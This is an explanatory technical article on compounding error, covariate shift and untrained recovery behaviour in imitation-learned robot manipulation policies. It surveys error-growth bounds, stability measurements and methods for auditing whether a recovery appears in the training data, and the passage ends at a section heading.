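# Compounding error and untrained recovery behaviour in robot manipulation policies learned by imitation

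## How manipulation policies are learned from demonstrations and how they leave them

A manipulation policy is the part of a robot's software that chooses, many times a second, how the arm and gripper should move next. It bases this choice on camera images, readings from the robot's joints and often a written instruction. Most general-purpose policies learn by imitation, in which people control the robot to perform a task and a neural network learns to copy them. The network never copies them exactly, and a small mistake can put the robot in a situation that is missing from the recordings and that it was never taught to handle. The robot may then try again, carry on with an empty gripper, freeze, or push harder.

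### Demonstrations and the cloning loss

Demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance, for instance with a joystick-like device, while a computer logs the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 competition over 50 household tasks in simulation, gave its entrants 10,000 such logs, totalling more than 1,200 hours. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), which describes the winning entry, reports that the data collectors split each task into steps and, when an operator fumbled a step, rolled the simulation back to the start of it. The logs therefore don't include the mistake or what the operator would have done to recover from it.

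Behaviour cloning is supervised training of a policy to output the action a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Call the situation the state, *s*. A loss ℓ(*s*, π) measures how far the action of policy π in state *s* lies from the demonstrator's, and training searches for the policy with the smallest average loss. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write this as

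$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]$$

where π\* is the demonstrator and $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of states that the demonstrator's own actions produce.

For a robot arm, ℓ could be the squared distance between the two actions. But people may do the same task with either the left hand or the right, and a network that minimises squared distance tends towards the average of the two, which may not accomplish the task. Many current policies use flow matching instead. Training mixes a demonstrated action sequence *a* with random noise ε in proportion *t*, so that $x_t = t\varepsilon + (1-t)a$, and penalises the squared error in the network's estimate of ε − *a*. At run time the network starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps to produce an action sequence. This is still behaviour cloning, since the demonstrators supply every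 target action and every state.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. *π*0.6* (2025), a post by the VLA developer Physical Intelligence, describes one that combines a 5-billion-parameter vision-language model with an added network, the "action expert", that produces the movements. Pretraining helps a robot find a cup but helps less with the rest of the task. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Physical AI*, recognising a new cup does not settle how to grip it.

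Most VLAs predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot executes partly or wholly without new observations. Executing a longer chunk therefore delays any correction. The winning BEHAVIOR policy predicts 30 actions, executes 26 and keeps the last four to connect with the next chunk. It normally compresses the 26 actions into 20 control steps at 30 steps a second, so the robot moves for two-thirds of a second without a new observation. Larchenko and colleagues turn off this compression around a grasp, so the chunk takes slightly longer there.

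In the BEHAVIOR policy, most actions are target positions for the joints, which the network expresses as offsets from the current positions. A low-level controller, running at a higher rate than the policy, compares the target with the measured position and drives the motors to close the gap. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a drone whose planner updates about 10 times a second while its flight controller tracks the planned path at about 200 times a second. Robot arms divide the work in much the same way. The controller pushes in the same way whether the gap remains because the arm is still moving or because a table is blocking it. If the controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and the target is 8 mm below the tabletop, the arm presses on the table with 8 newtons for as long as the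 policy keeps commanding that target.

### A cup slips

For example, a robot may be instructed to put a cup on a shelf, where every demonstration shows the same clean sequence of reaching, closing the gripper, lifting, carrying and releasing.

The policy predicts a chunk in which the gripper closes 8 mm to one side of where it should. This error is small as measured by the cloning loss, and it may have no effect. With a light, round cup, the closing fingers often push the object into the middle, and the next image looks normal. This time, one fingertip lands on the rim, and the cup slips out, tips over and rolls ten centimetres to the left. Meanwhile, the robot executes the rest of the chunk and lifts the gripper on schedule.

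The next camera image shows a closed gripper with nothing in it and a cup lying on its side. In the demonstrations a closed gripper always holds the cup, and a cup on the table always comes with an open gripper. Each half of the image is familiar and the combination appears nowhere. The robot is now in an off-demonstration state: a state far from every state in the demonstrations used to train the policy. (What should count as "far" is a real difficulty, since most of the pixels are perfectly ordinary.)

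The network outputs an action for any image, but its training included no example of the right action for this one. Perhaps the arm swings left and knocks the cup off the table. Compounding error is the growth of a policy's deviation over an episode, here from 8 millimetres to ten centimetres before the arm hits the cup. It occurs because each error leads to states where further error is more likely or larger.

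Underneath lies covariate shift, the difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy brings about when it runs. The cloning objective averaged the loss over the demonstrator's states. What counts at run time is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]$$

the same loss averaged over the states that π itself reaches. Ross and colleagues note that nobody can compute $d_\pi$ when the system's dynamics are unknown and complex; one can only sample it by running the policy. More demonstrations of the same clean kind therefore help in a limited way. They can make the first slip rarer, but they contain nothing about the state after it.

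The cause of the missed grasp is given in this example, but it would not be in a real log. Gao and colleagues describe a similar missed grasp on a cup and list an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grasp and late execution as possible causes. Distinguishing between these causes requires evidence from the components involved.

### What the robot may do next

Four outcomes cover most of what can follow.

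| Outcome | What the arm does after the cup slips | Relation to the demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrated recovery | Opens, backs off, grasps the fallen cup | At least one shows this correction for this kind of failure |
| Untrained recovery | Makes a similar corrective motion, or an odd one of its own | None shows it for this kind of failure |
| Persistence | Carries nothing to the shelf and opens the gripper there | They show the motion, but with a cup in the gripper |
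| Stalling | Hovers or twitches with the gripper closed | They show no way on from here |

Stalling was common in the BEHAVIOR entry. The robot would close its gripper on empty air and get stuck, because almost no demonstration showed a gripper reopening after it had closed. Larchenko and colleagues added a hand-written rule that opens the gripper completely if it is closed at a stage of the task where the gripper was never closed in the demonstrations. This rule alone roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where failed grasps were common.

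The entrants also saw untrained recoveries, but they describe the importance of these differently in two parts of their report. In one, they write that the robot sometimes learned to reopen the gripper without training data for it, but that these cases were rare and added little to the overall success rate. In the other, they write that training on all 50 tasks produced a wide range of recoveries that single-task models lacked, such as picking up fallen objects, and that this was a key factor in improving the model. The two passages may concern different behaviours. The entrants say they put winning ahead of careful ablations, and their network started from the pretrained weights of an earlier VLA, so some of the recoveries may have come from older robot data.

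A policy that persists after a failure can look purposeful. *FoRe* (2026), which proposes a separate retry policy for failed grasps, shows a VLA performing the transport motion while the object remains on the table. The BEHAVIOR robot sometimes kept trying to drive its base forward against an obstacle.

Some behaviour is hard to classify as either retrying or persisting. In tests of a low-cost arm with a soft gripper, *VILAS* (2026) records trials in which the gripper repeatedly opened and closed at the target without completing a grasp. Each reopening is a retry, but the robot stays in a stage that keeps failing. *FAR* (2026), a method for improving retries, is motivated by the same problem, that policies tend to repeat their mistakes. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, a benchmark built from simulated failures, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that models without recovery skill often make the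 consequences of a failure worse by retrying the failed action.

A recovery learned from demonstrations can look identical on video to an untrained one. *Physical Words* (2026) describes a robot hand that fails to grasp a shuttlecock, returns to the approach motion and tries again. Whether this recovery counts as untrained depends entirely on what the training data contains.

### Limits written for the intended task

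The distinction matters most to the people who specify what the robot may not do. Gao and colleagues define a task as a goal together with constraints on reaching it, and people usually write the constraints with the intended motion in mind. For the cup, the constraints might limit grip force during lifting, require the cup to stay upright while it is carried, and keep the robot out of a certain area on the way to the shelf. After the slip, the rule about keeping the cup upright no longer applies. A regrasp brings the fingers down to table height at a spot they would never reach in the intended task, possibly next to the hand of a person reaching for the same cup.

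A demonstrated recovery is recorded in the training data, so people can review it and set limits on it. Persistence is harder to rule out because every motion is part of the permitted task. A robot that pours tea where the cup should have been may break no rule about pouring. No specification covers an untrained recovery, and when one succeeds it looks like competence, so people can easily accept it without scrutiny. Stalling is often the safest of the four behaviours, but not when the robot has a pan over a flame.

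Hand-written fixes can have the same gap. The BEHAVIOR rule that opens the gripper relies on an estimate of the current task stage, and the network's raw estimates sometimes jumped far ahead, though a voting filter smoothed them. A wrong trigger lowers the score in simulation, but it would make a real arm drop a full cup it was holding.

### From road images to robot arms

The problem is much older than VLAs. In 1988, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* presented a small neural network that steered a converted van from camera and laser images after training on simulated pictures of roads. He ran into the problem as soon as he switched to learning from a human driver in real time. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains that a person who drives down the centre of the road never shows the network how to get back there.

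Pomerleau used software to create the missing states. It shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to the side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. It also changed the steering label on each copy to the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a simpler version that only shifted the image sideways, seven times each way in steps of 25 centimetres. After about five minutes of training while a person drove at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour. Neither paper reports a run without the altered images, so it is hard to say how much they contributed.

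Pomerleau trained the network on synthetic examples of recovery that nobody had driven. Because the camera's position above a flat road was known, he could calculate both the new image and the right steering angle from geometry. Geometry is not enough for a tipped cup, because where it rolls depends on friction and on the exact contact with the finger, and the right response is a sequence of motions.

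Ross and Bagnell formalized the problem of compounding error in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Supervised learning ordinarily assumes that a model's outputs don't affect its later inputs, but a learned policy's outputs do, so its errors compound. Their bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length. In 2011, they and Gordon introduced DAgger, which asks the expert for the right action in states the learner itself has reached.

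Fifteen years after that first analysis, Physical Intelligence gave nearly the same account of VLAs in a post. The robot makes a small mistake, such as putting its gripper in slightly the wrong spot, missing a grasp or knocking something over. This leaves it in a situation that differs a little from its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. According to the company, imitation alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time but hardly ever every time. The post argues for the company's own remedy, and its graphs show success rates and throughput rather than drift, so it is more a report from practitioners than a measurement of the mechanism.

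Liu and colleagues collected 2,178 simulated states in which policies had already gone wrong but could still complete the task, and tested six models from those states. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that completes 97.1% of the standard tasks, completed 20.8% from the failure states. Its success rate was between 39% and 57%, depending on the task suite, when repeating the failed action would have been enough, but below 9% in every suite when it first had to clear an obstruction that the failure had caused. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss of skill because the benchmark selects states that some policy had found difficult. The scores count only completed tasks, so they do not show how many of the failed runs ended in persistence, stalling or an unsuccessful retry.

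## Estimating how fast small errors grow

In the cup example, an 8 mm error left the cup ten centimetres out of place. How typical that is depends on how often a policy makes such an error, and on whether the arm and the objects around it then shrink or enlarge the error. Most work on this question consists of proofs. Their results range from errors that grow in proportion to the length of the task to errors that grow by a fixed percentage at every step. The results differ because the proofs start from different assumptions, some of which fit a robot arm much better than others.

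### Mistakes that nobody repairs

Ross and Bagnell treated every action as either right or wrong. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the total cost that policy π runs up on average. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the steps of the demonstrator's own runs. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

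Until its first wrong action, the policy passes through the same states as the demonstrator and incurs the same cost. In the worst case, every step after that adds a full point of extra cost. The chance that the first mistake has happened by any given step is at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each of the T steps, which is Tε. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε per step, and T × Tε over the whole task.

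For ε = 0.001 and T = 300, which is ten seconds at 30 actions a second, the bound is 300² × 0.001 = 90 steps of cost. A policy that matches the demonstrator 99.9% of the time can therefore lose up to 30% of the task.

The loss gets that high only if the mistakes come early. The total chance of a mistake is 300 × 0.001 = 0.3. If all of it falls on the first step, perhaps because the policy sometimes reaches for the wrong object, then 30% of runs lose all 300 steps, and the average loss is 90 steps. Ross and colleagues quote an example from the 2010 paper whose cost, (1 − εT)J(π\*) + T²ε, has this form. If the chance is spread evenly, at 0.001 per step, about 26% of runs contain a mistake and the average loss is about 41 steps. That is less than half the bound, but still far more than the 0.3 steps expected if every mistake lasted a single step.

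The bound is quadratic because it assumes that the policy doesn't recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues also bound the extra cost when the demonstrator could recover from one. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy has error rate ε in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most *u*Tε. With *u* = 10 steps, the bound in the example is 3 steps of cost instead of 90.

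For a cup that the gripper has nudged a centimetre, *u* might be a second's worth of regrasping. For a cup that has gone over the edge of the table, it is the rest of the episode. The catch is that ε now refers to the policy's own states, where cloning has no data. (DAgger collects data there, which is how it gets a bound of this kind.)

### Log-loss and whole episodes

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning need not lead to T² growth in error, which people had long thought unavoidable. They analysed policies that output a probability for each possible action and are trained with the log-loss, which sums log(1/probability) over the demonstrated actions. Language models learn to predict the next token with the same loss.

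Their proof treats each episode as a whole. Let *p* be the probability that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator at least once in an episode. We can measure it by running the demonstrator and checking what the policy would have done at each step, or by running the policy and asking the demonstrator what it would have done. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, both methods give the same *p*, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. A *p* measured in the demonstrator's states therefore also holds in the states the policy reaches on its own. If R is the largest total reward possible in an episode, the policy earns on average at most R × *p* less than the demonstrator.

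In the example above, *p* is up to 0.3 and R is 300, so the loss is again up to 90 steps. Foster and colleagues did not find that mistakes do less damage than Ross and Bagnell thought. They found that *p* falls faster as the number of demonstrations *n* increases. The older analysis bounded the error per step and then multiplied by T to cover the episode. With log-loss, the bound applies to the episode directly:

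$$\text{reward lost} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose among. The length of the task enters only through R. If the sole reward is 1 for finishing, a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If every step carries a reward, the loss grows linearly with T.

The theorem holds under three conditions. First, the set Π must contain the demonstrator's policy, so the theorem does not cover a person who acts on something the cameras cannot see. Second, the policy must use the same network at every step, as VLAs do, because otherwise |Π| grows with T. Third, the demonstrator must be deterministic, which people are not. Foster and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is not deterministic and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations may again have to grow with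 T².

The condition that matters most for robots is that the proof requires actions to agree exactly. A language model can output the same token as the person it copies, but a robot policy that outputs a target position as a real number will almost never output the same number. Even a difference of a thousandth of a millimetre counts as a disagreement, so *p* is 1 from the first step and the bound allows the entire reward to be lost.

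*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes this precise with a very easy learning problem. The learner sees *n* noise-free values of a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. It can reduce its typical error to 1/*n*, but in the worst case the expected right-or-wrong loss stays at 1 for every *n*. The T²ε bound is then useless, because ε is also 1.

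Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking figure with six continuous action dimensions, and the gap between imitator and expert stayed flat as they lengthened the episodes. This is encouraging, but it seems the theorem cannot explain it, since the expert was deterministic and the imitator's outputs came from a Gaussian distribution. The imitator also had the same network architecture as the expert, which is impossible when the expert is a person.

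Rounding the actions into bins, as some VLAs do, makes the set of actions finite but adds a small error at every step. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that the robot's dynamics carry these errors forward, so the analysis still needs stable dynamics and a smooth policy. The useful question for continuous actions is therefore how far an error moves the robot and how that displacement changes afterwards.

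### When a disturbance fades

Control theory has a property for this. Take two copies of a system, start them in slightly different states and feed them slightly different inputs. The system has exponential incremental stability if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every pair of starting states and every pair of input sequences,

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

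Here *x* and *x*′ are the states of the two copies, and *u* and *u*′ are their inputs. The first term on the right is what remains of the initial difference, which shrinks by the factor ρ at every step. Input differences in the sum shrink at the same rate, so an input error made 20 steps ago counts for ρ²⁰ of its original size. If the inputs never differ by more than *d*, the sum never exceeds C*d*/(1 − ρ), however long the robot runs.

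The simplest example has one dimension. Let *x* be the distance in millimetres between the robot and where it should be, and let the policy add 1 mm of error at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + 1\ \text{mm}$$

| *a* | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.3 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 25 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 98 mm | 1,164 mm |

If each step adds 1 mm of error, the total settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 mm when *a* = 0.9. When *a* = 1.1, it reaches 1.16 m after 50 steps, which is less than two seconds at 30 steps a second. Reducing the error added per step to 0.1 mm lowers the stable system's final error to 1 mm, but the unstable system still reaches 1.16 m only about 24 steps later.

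The number *a* depends on both the robot and the policy. Suppose a displaced arm, left alone, keeps 90% of its displacement from one step to the next. If the policy reacts by moving the arm further in the same direction by 20% of the displacement, *a* becomes 1.1. The instability comes from the policy's reaction to a state it has no data about, since the robot alone is stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the robot and the learned policy together satisfy the definition, the extra cost in execution is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the error on the demonstrator's states summed over the episode, where L limits how fast the policy's output changes with the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, that factor is 30, and it does not depend on T. The condition is hard to establish because demonstrations are evidence that the robot is stable with the demonstrator in control, not with the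 learned policy in control.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

One might hope that the condition takes care of itself when the robot is stable on its own, the demonstrator keeps it stable too, and the policy copies the demonstrator closely. Simchowitz and colleagues show that it does not. Their proof builds two systems that a learner cannot tell apart. With one choice of their free parameter (0.4), the two look like this, where *x* and *y* are the state, *u* and *v* are the policy's two commands, and a plus sign marks the value at the next step:

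$$\text{System 1:}\quad x^+ = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y^+ = -0.6x + 0.2y + v$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad x^+ = -0.9x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y^+ = 0.2y + v$$

With no commands, both systems return to zero. System 1 does so despite the 1.4 because a positive *x* pushes *y* below zero, and a negative *y* pulls *x* back.

The demonstrator of system 1 uses *u* = −1.4*x* − 0.6*y* and *v* = 0.6*x*. The demonstrator of system 2 uses *u* = 0.9*x* − 0.6*y* and *v* = 0. Both bring their systems to zero. If every demonstration starts with *x* = 0, both demonstrators command *u* = −0.6*y*, *x* stays at zero, and *y* shrinks to a fifth of its previous value at every step. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical and contain no information about how to react when *x* is not zero.

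A learner that copies the recordings will command *u* = −0.6*y* + *kx*, where *kx* is its reaction to *x*. The first term cancels the 0.6*y* in both systems, which removes the pull that kept system 1 stable and leaves *x*⁺ = (1.4 + *k*)*x* in system 1 and *x*⁺ = (−0.9 + *k*)*x* in system 2. The error shrinks in system 1 only if *k* is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system 2 only if *k* is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of *k* works for both. The best compromise is *k* = −0.25, which makes the error grow by 15% per step in either system, turning 1 mm into about 1.1 m after 50 steps.

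The learner could avoid this by issuing no commands, since both systems are stable without them, but it would then no longer be imitating the expert.

The rest of the proof has to get a first error into *x*. For this, Simchowitz and colleagues start half of the episodes in a separate region, where the demonstrator's action is a curved function that *n* demonstrations pin down only to within some error ε_n. That error knocks the learner slightly off the line *x* = 0. The result is a family of problems in which a suitable algorithm gets the error on the demonstrator's states down to about ε_n, but for any algorithm that returns a policy of a certain simple kind, some problem in the family makes the expected cost of running it at least

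$$C_2\,\min\{\,1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\,\}$$

where C₂ is a constant and L and M limit how steep and how curved the policy is. Growth of 5% per step multiplies an error by 11 over 50 steps and by more than two million over 300, so on long tasks the ceiling on the right takes over. The large errors also occur with a fixed probability, so they are not confined to a few freak runs.

A policy is "simple" if it is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and is either deterministic or simply stochastic, meaning that the randomness in its actions has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary network trained on squared error qualifies. The result holds however the learner uses the data, so offline reinforcement learning does no better, provided it also returns a simple policy and never tries actions on the robot.

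The bound depends on each of these restrictions. A policy with memory could use its first errors to identify which system it was in and adjust its actions. Policies that generate actions by removing noise, as in flow matching, need not be simply stochastic. A separate theorem shows that errors still compound for a wider class of random policies, though the compounding can be much milder. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that policies with long enough action chunks also avoid the bound when the robot is stable on its own.

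Simchowitz and colleagues ran behaviour cloning on a simulated system of this kind. As training continued, error on held-out demonstrations fell while error during execution rose. Over long runs, random noise commands stayed closer to the target than any learned policy did. The system was built to be hard, so this isn't evidence about typical robot tasks, but it does show that validation loss can't serve as a general proxy for drift.

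If the robot may be unstable without feedback, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential error growth in general. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of C₂ min{2^T ε_n, 1} for every such learning algorithm and every kind of policy, including policies with memory. For T = 300, the proof requires a state with at least 52 dimensions. A seven-joint arm has only 14, counting positions and velocities, but each loose rigid object adds 12. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) also finds that when the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, a policy's error can compound as 2^T even if the policy meets a standard bound on supervised error.

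Both lower bounds from Simchowitz and colleagues depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict training to policies that stabilise the robot, though the search might be impractically slow.

The other solution is to change the demonstration data. The two-system argument no longer holds if the demonstrations sometimes stray from *x* = 0, because they then show how the demonstrator reacts. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning with a smooth policy is enough if the demonstrated states are spread smoothly in every direction around the usual path and the demonstrator keeps the robot stable. The execution error is then at most proportional to T times the error on the demonstrations, plus a small term for the thinly covered edges. Skilled operators tend not to produce this spread, because they repeat a clean motion along nearly the same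 path. Zhang and colleagues create it by adding noise to the demonstrator's commands.

### Free motion and contact

Zhang and colleagues argue that position control makes the robot arm itself stable. The low-level controller pulls the arm towards the commanded position, so two arms that start a centimetre apart and receive the same sequence of targets end up in the same place.

The argument holds only if targets are fixed in space. If each command is instead an offset from the arm's current position, a displaced arm given the same commands moves parallel to the intended path. Then *a* is 1, and only the policy's response to its observations can correct the displacement.

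Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, works out what the controller does with errors in the targets. For a single joint whose policy makes a fresh random error at every moment, the variance of the position error settles at

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \times \text{stiffness}}{2 \times \text{damping}}$$

where σ² is the strength of the random errors and damping is the controller's resistance to speed. Halving the stiffness halves the variance and so cuts the typical position error by about 29%. A constant error behaves differently. If the policy always aims 8 mm to the left, Seo's equation of motion has the arm come to rest 8 mm to the left at any stiffness, because nothing averages out.

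Seo's bound on the probability of leaving a safe tube around the demonstrated path depends on the validation loss multiplied by the controller's amplification. The controller setting with the lower validation loss can therefore be the worse choice. Seo cites experiments by Bronars and colleagues in which soft, heavily damped settings succeeded more often than stiff ones despite a higher validation loss.

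All of that concerns the arm, but in manipulation the state also includes the objects. A cup that starts 10 mm further left stays 10 mm further left while the arm moves through the air, whatever targets the controller tracks. Incremental stability requires such differences to die out under identical inputs, so an arm with a loose cup in front of it isn't incrementally stable, even if the arm alone is. The cup's displacement doesn't grow while nothing touches the cup, but it doesn't shrink either until the policy responds to it.

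Contact is harder to fit into this kind of estimate. If two runs differ by 0.2 mm as a peg arrives at a hole, the peg may slide in 30 mm in one and catch on the rim in the other. The constant C would then have to be at least 150. If the runs differed by only 0.01 mm and still had these two outcomes, C would have to be at least 3,000, and no finite value works for every such pair. A slipping grasp has the same kind of threshold, since a cup either stays in the gripper or falls. The theorems that bound drift all assume smoothness or a finite C, so they don't apply across such an event.

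Some contacts shrink errors. Closing fingers can centre a cup, and a bevelled hole can guide a peg. Gripper and fixture designers rely on this.

Zhang and colleagues assume throughout that the demonstrator can bring the system back after a limited disturbance. This more basic assumption fails when the robot drops a cup on the floor out of reach, because no one steering the arm could retrieve it.

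### Measuring the growth rate

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured growth directly on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. The procedure is simple enough to copy:

1. Restore the simulator to a chosen state and replay the recorded actions that follow it.
2. Do this again with a small random error in the translation part of the first action only. Goyal sets its size to the policy's typical error on held-out demonstrations.
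3. Record the distance between the two runs at each step, usually over 24 steps, and fit a straight line to its logarithm. The slope λ is the growth rate, and *a* in the scalar example corresponds to e^λ.
4. Repeat with other random errors. Call the state stable or unstable only if the average slope is both large enough to matter and clearly distinguishable from zero.

This tests the robot and its surroundings without feedback. To test them together with the policy, Goyal lets the policy choose every action after the disturbance. Both runs use the same random numbers so that the policy's randomness isn't counted as drift.

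Most states were classified as neither stable nor unstable because the slope was too small or too uncertain. Among the rest, error growth was more common than decay. Growth rarely became clear decay when the policy was allowed to react, which suggests that looking at the scene more often will not by itself correct errors.

Errors typically grew slowly. On recorded human demonstrations, the median rate was 0.009 per step for moving a can, 0.015 for lifting a block and 0.017 for fitting a square nut onto a peg, and it was highest for hanging up a tool. At a rate of 0.015, an error grows by about 43% over 24 steps, whereas it would grow nearly thirtyfold at the constructed system's 15% per step.

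Extending that rate over a whole task would be wrong. At 0.015 per step, 1 mm would become 9 cm after 300 steps, but Goyal found that errors tend to grow fastest just after the disturbance, so a short window can greatly overstate the growth over a longer one. A short window can also understate differences, as in the table for the scalar example, where *a* = 0.9 and *a* = 1.1 are only 9 mm apart after 10 steps. An engineer should fit several windows and report each rate with its window.

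On a real robot, the exact state cannot be restored, so the disturbance has to be clearly larger than the scatter between repeated resets. This makes the measurement laborious, so it is worth choosing which states to test. *DRAP* (2026) describes an easier way to screen them, which approximates the physics around each demonstrated state with a linear model and ranks the states by how much a disturbance would grow in one step. The score is only relative, so it can show that the moment before a grasp deserves more attention than the approach, but it does not give a distance in millimetres.

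Error rates are easier to obtain, but they require a tolerance, such as 5 mm near a grasp, because exact agreement is impossible. The error rate ε is then the share of actions on held-out demonstrations that miss by more than the tolerance. If ε is 0.001, T²ε = 90 is a reasonable first estimate of the harm unrepaired mistakes could do. With a tolerance, this figure is no longer a guaranteed bound, because smaller errors also move the robot and can add up.

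How much compounding matters also depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied the number of demonstrations and looked at how many actions a policy should execute before observing again. Compounding error was a significant factor only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. With more data, a more important factor was whether the demonstrator's actions depended only on the current state or also on what came before.

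The factors 1.05 and 2 in the lower bounds come from systems that Simchowitz and colleagues designed for their proofs. Nobody has measured them on a robot, so they can't be used to forecast how fast a real policy's errors will grow. The bounds are still useful for judging safety arguments, because they show that in some systems a policy can drift exponentially from the demonstrated path even when its validation loss is low, the arm is stable and the operators were skilled. A developer who relies on those three conditions to argue that a policy will stay close to the path still needs evidence of how it reacts slightly off the path. That evidence has to come from running the policy there or from data that covers those states.

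For drops and jams, an average growth rate is of little use to an engineer, who would do better to count how often they happen and how often recovery is still possible. If the cup slips in 2% of runs and ends up on the floor in half of those, then 1% of runs fail whatever the policy does next, and recovery is possible only in the other half of the slips.

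## Checking whether a recovery was ever demonstrated

Suppose the cup slips but stays on the table, and the robot opens its gripper, backs off and picks the cup up from its side. If nobody on the team remembers recording that recovery, that is weak evidence that it is untrained. Other people recorded most of the data a VLA learns from, and the team's own demonstrations may contain slips that nobody wrote down.

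Determining whether a policy learned a recovery from demonstrations requires defining the failure, searching the fine-tuning data (the demonstrations that adapt a pretrained policy to one robot and task) and the pretraining data for matching episodes, and retraining the policy without them. The searches identify episodes the policy could have copied, but only retraining tests whether the recovery depends on them.

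| Step | Positive result | Negative result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search the fine-tuning data | Somebody demonstrated the recovery for this task | Pretraining may have supplied it |
| Search the pretraining data | Somebody demonstrated it, perhaps with another robot or by hand | The search may have missed it |
| Retrain without the matches | The recovery disappears, so it depended on those episodes | The recovery survives, so it comes from episodes the search missed or from a new mix of ordinary motions |

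### Defining the failure and the recovery

A usable definition of recovery refers to things that a log contains. *VLCP* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites the robot's control code while the task runs, counts a failed grasp when the hand is at the object and the gripper has closed but the object has not risen. The episode counts as recovered if a later block of code secures and lifts the object. Of 75 episodes, 55 had at least one failed grasp, and 15 of those 55 recovered. Reading the recovered episodes also ruled out physical accidents. An auditor should do the same, since a cup can roll back into an open gripper by itself.

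Whether a recovery counts as demonstrated can depend on how narrowly the failure is defined. For example, a robot might recover after a missed grasp leaves a cup on its side, when the closest demonstration shows an operator missing an upright cup and trying again. That demonstration is a precedent if the failure is defined as "missed grasp", but not if it is defined as "cup on its side after a missed grasp". Under a narrow enough definition, every recovery counts as untrained, so the auditor should choose a definition before searching and, if the answer depends on that choice, report the result under both the broad and narrow definitions.

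*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the corrective motion. When a person takes over from the policy at time *t*, the actions that follow are a recovery segment if they end in a state that the demonstrations visit before *t*, and a correction segment if they end in a state that the demonstrations visit after *t*. Moving the gripper back above the cup would be a recovery, and grasping and lifting the cup would be a correction.

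If the cup is lying on its side, the robot has not, strictly speaking, reached a familiar state, even when the arm is back where it was in the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues guided their operators with a heat map of where the grippers had been in earlier demonstrations, which left out the positions of objects. An auditor can use the same simplification if they state it.

### Recoveries in expert data

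Expert demonstrations can contain mistakes. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used public dataset of teleoperated manipulation, and found at least one recovery in 3.68% of the episodes and at least one correction in 16.58%. DROID has about 76,000 episodes, so the sample probably had about 760, which matches the percentages if 28 episodes had a recovery and 126 had a correction. If the sample was random, the full dataset contains roughly 2,000 to 4,000 episodes with a recovery.

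The count involves some judgement, because Hu and colleagues wrote their definition for a person taking over from a policy. In DROID a person is in control throughout, so somebody had to decide which movements repaired a slip. Readers also can't tell from the percentages which failures the recoveries followed, so thousands of recoveries could include hundreds from missed grasps and none from a tipped cup.

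Hu and colleagues give the figures to show that recoveries are scarce in ordinary data, which is their reason for collecting more. An auditor worries instead that even a few examples may be enough to teach a policy to retry. For any policy trained on DROID, the safer starting assumption is that the training data includes retries after common failures such as missed grasps.

### Searching the data

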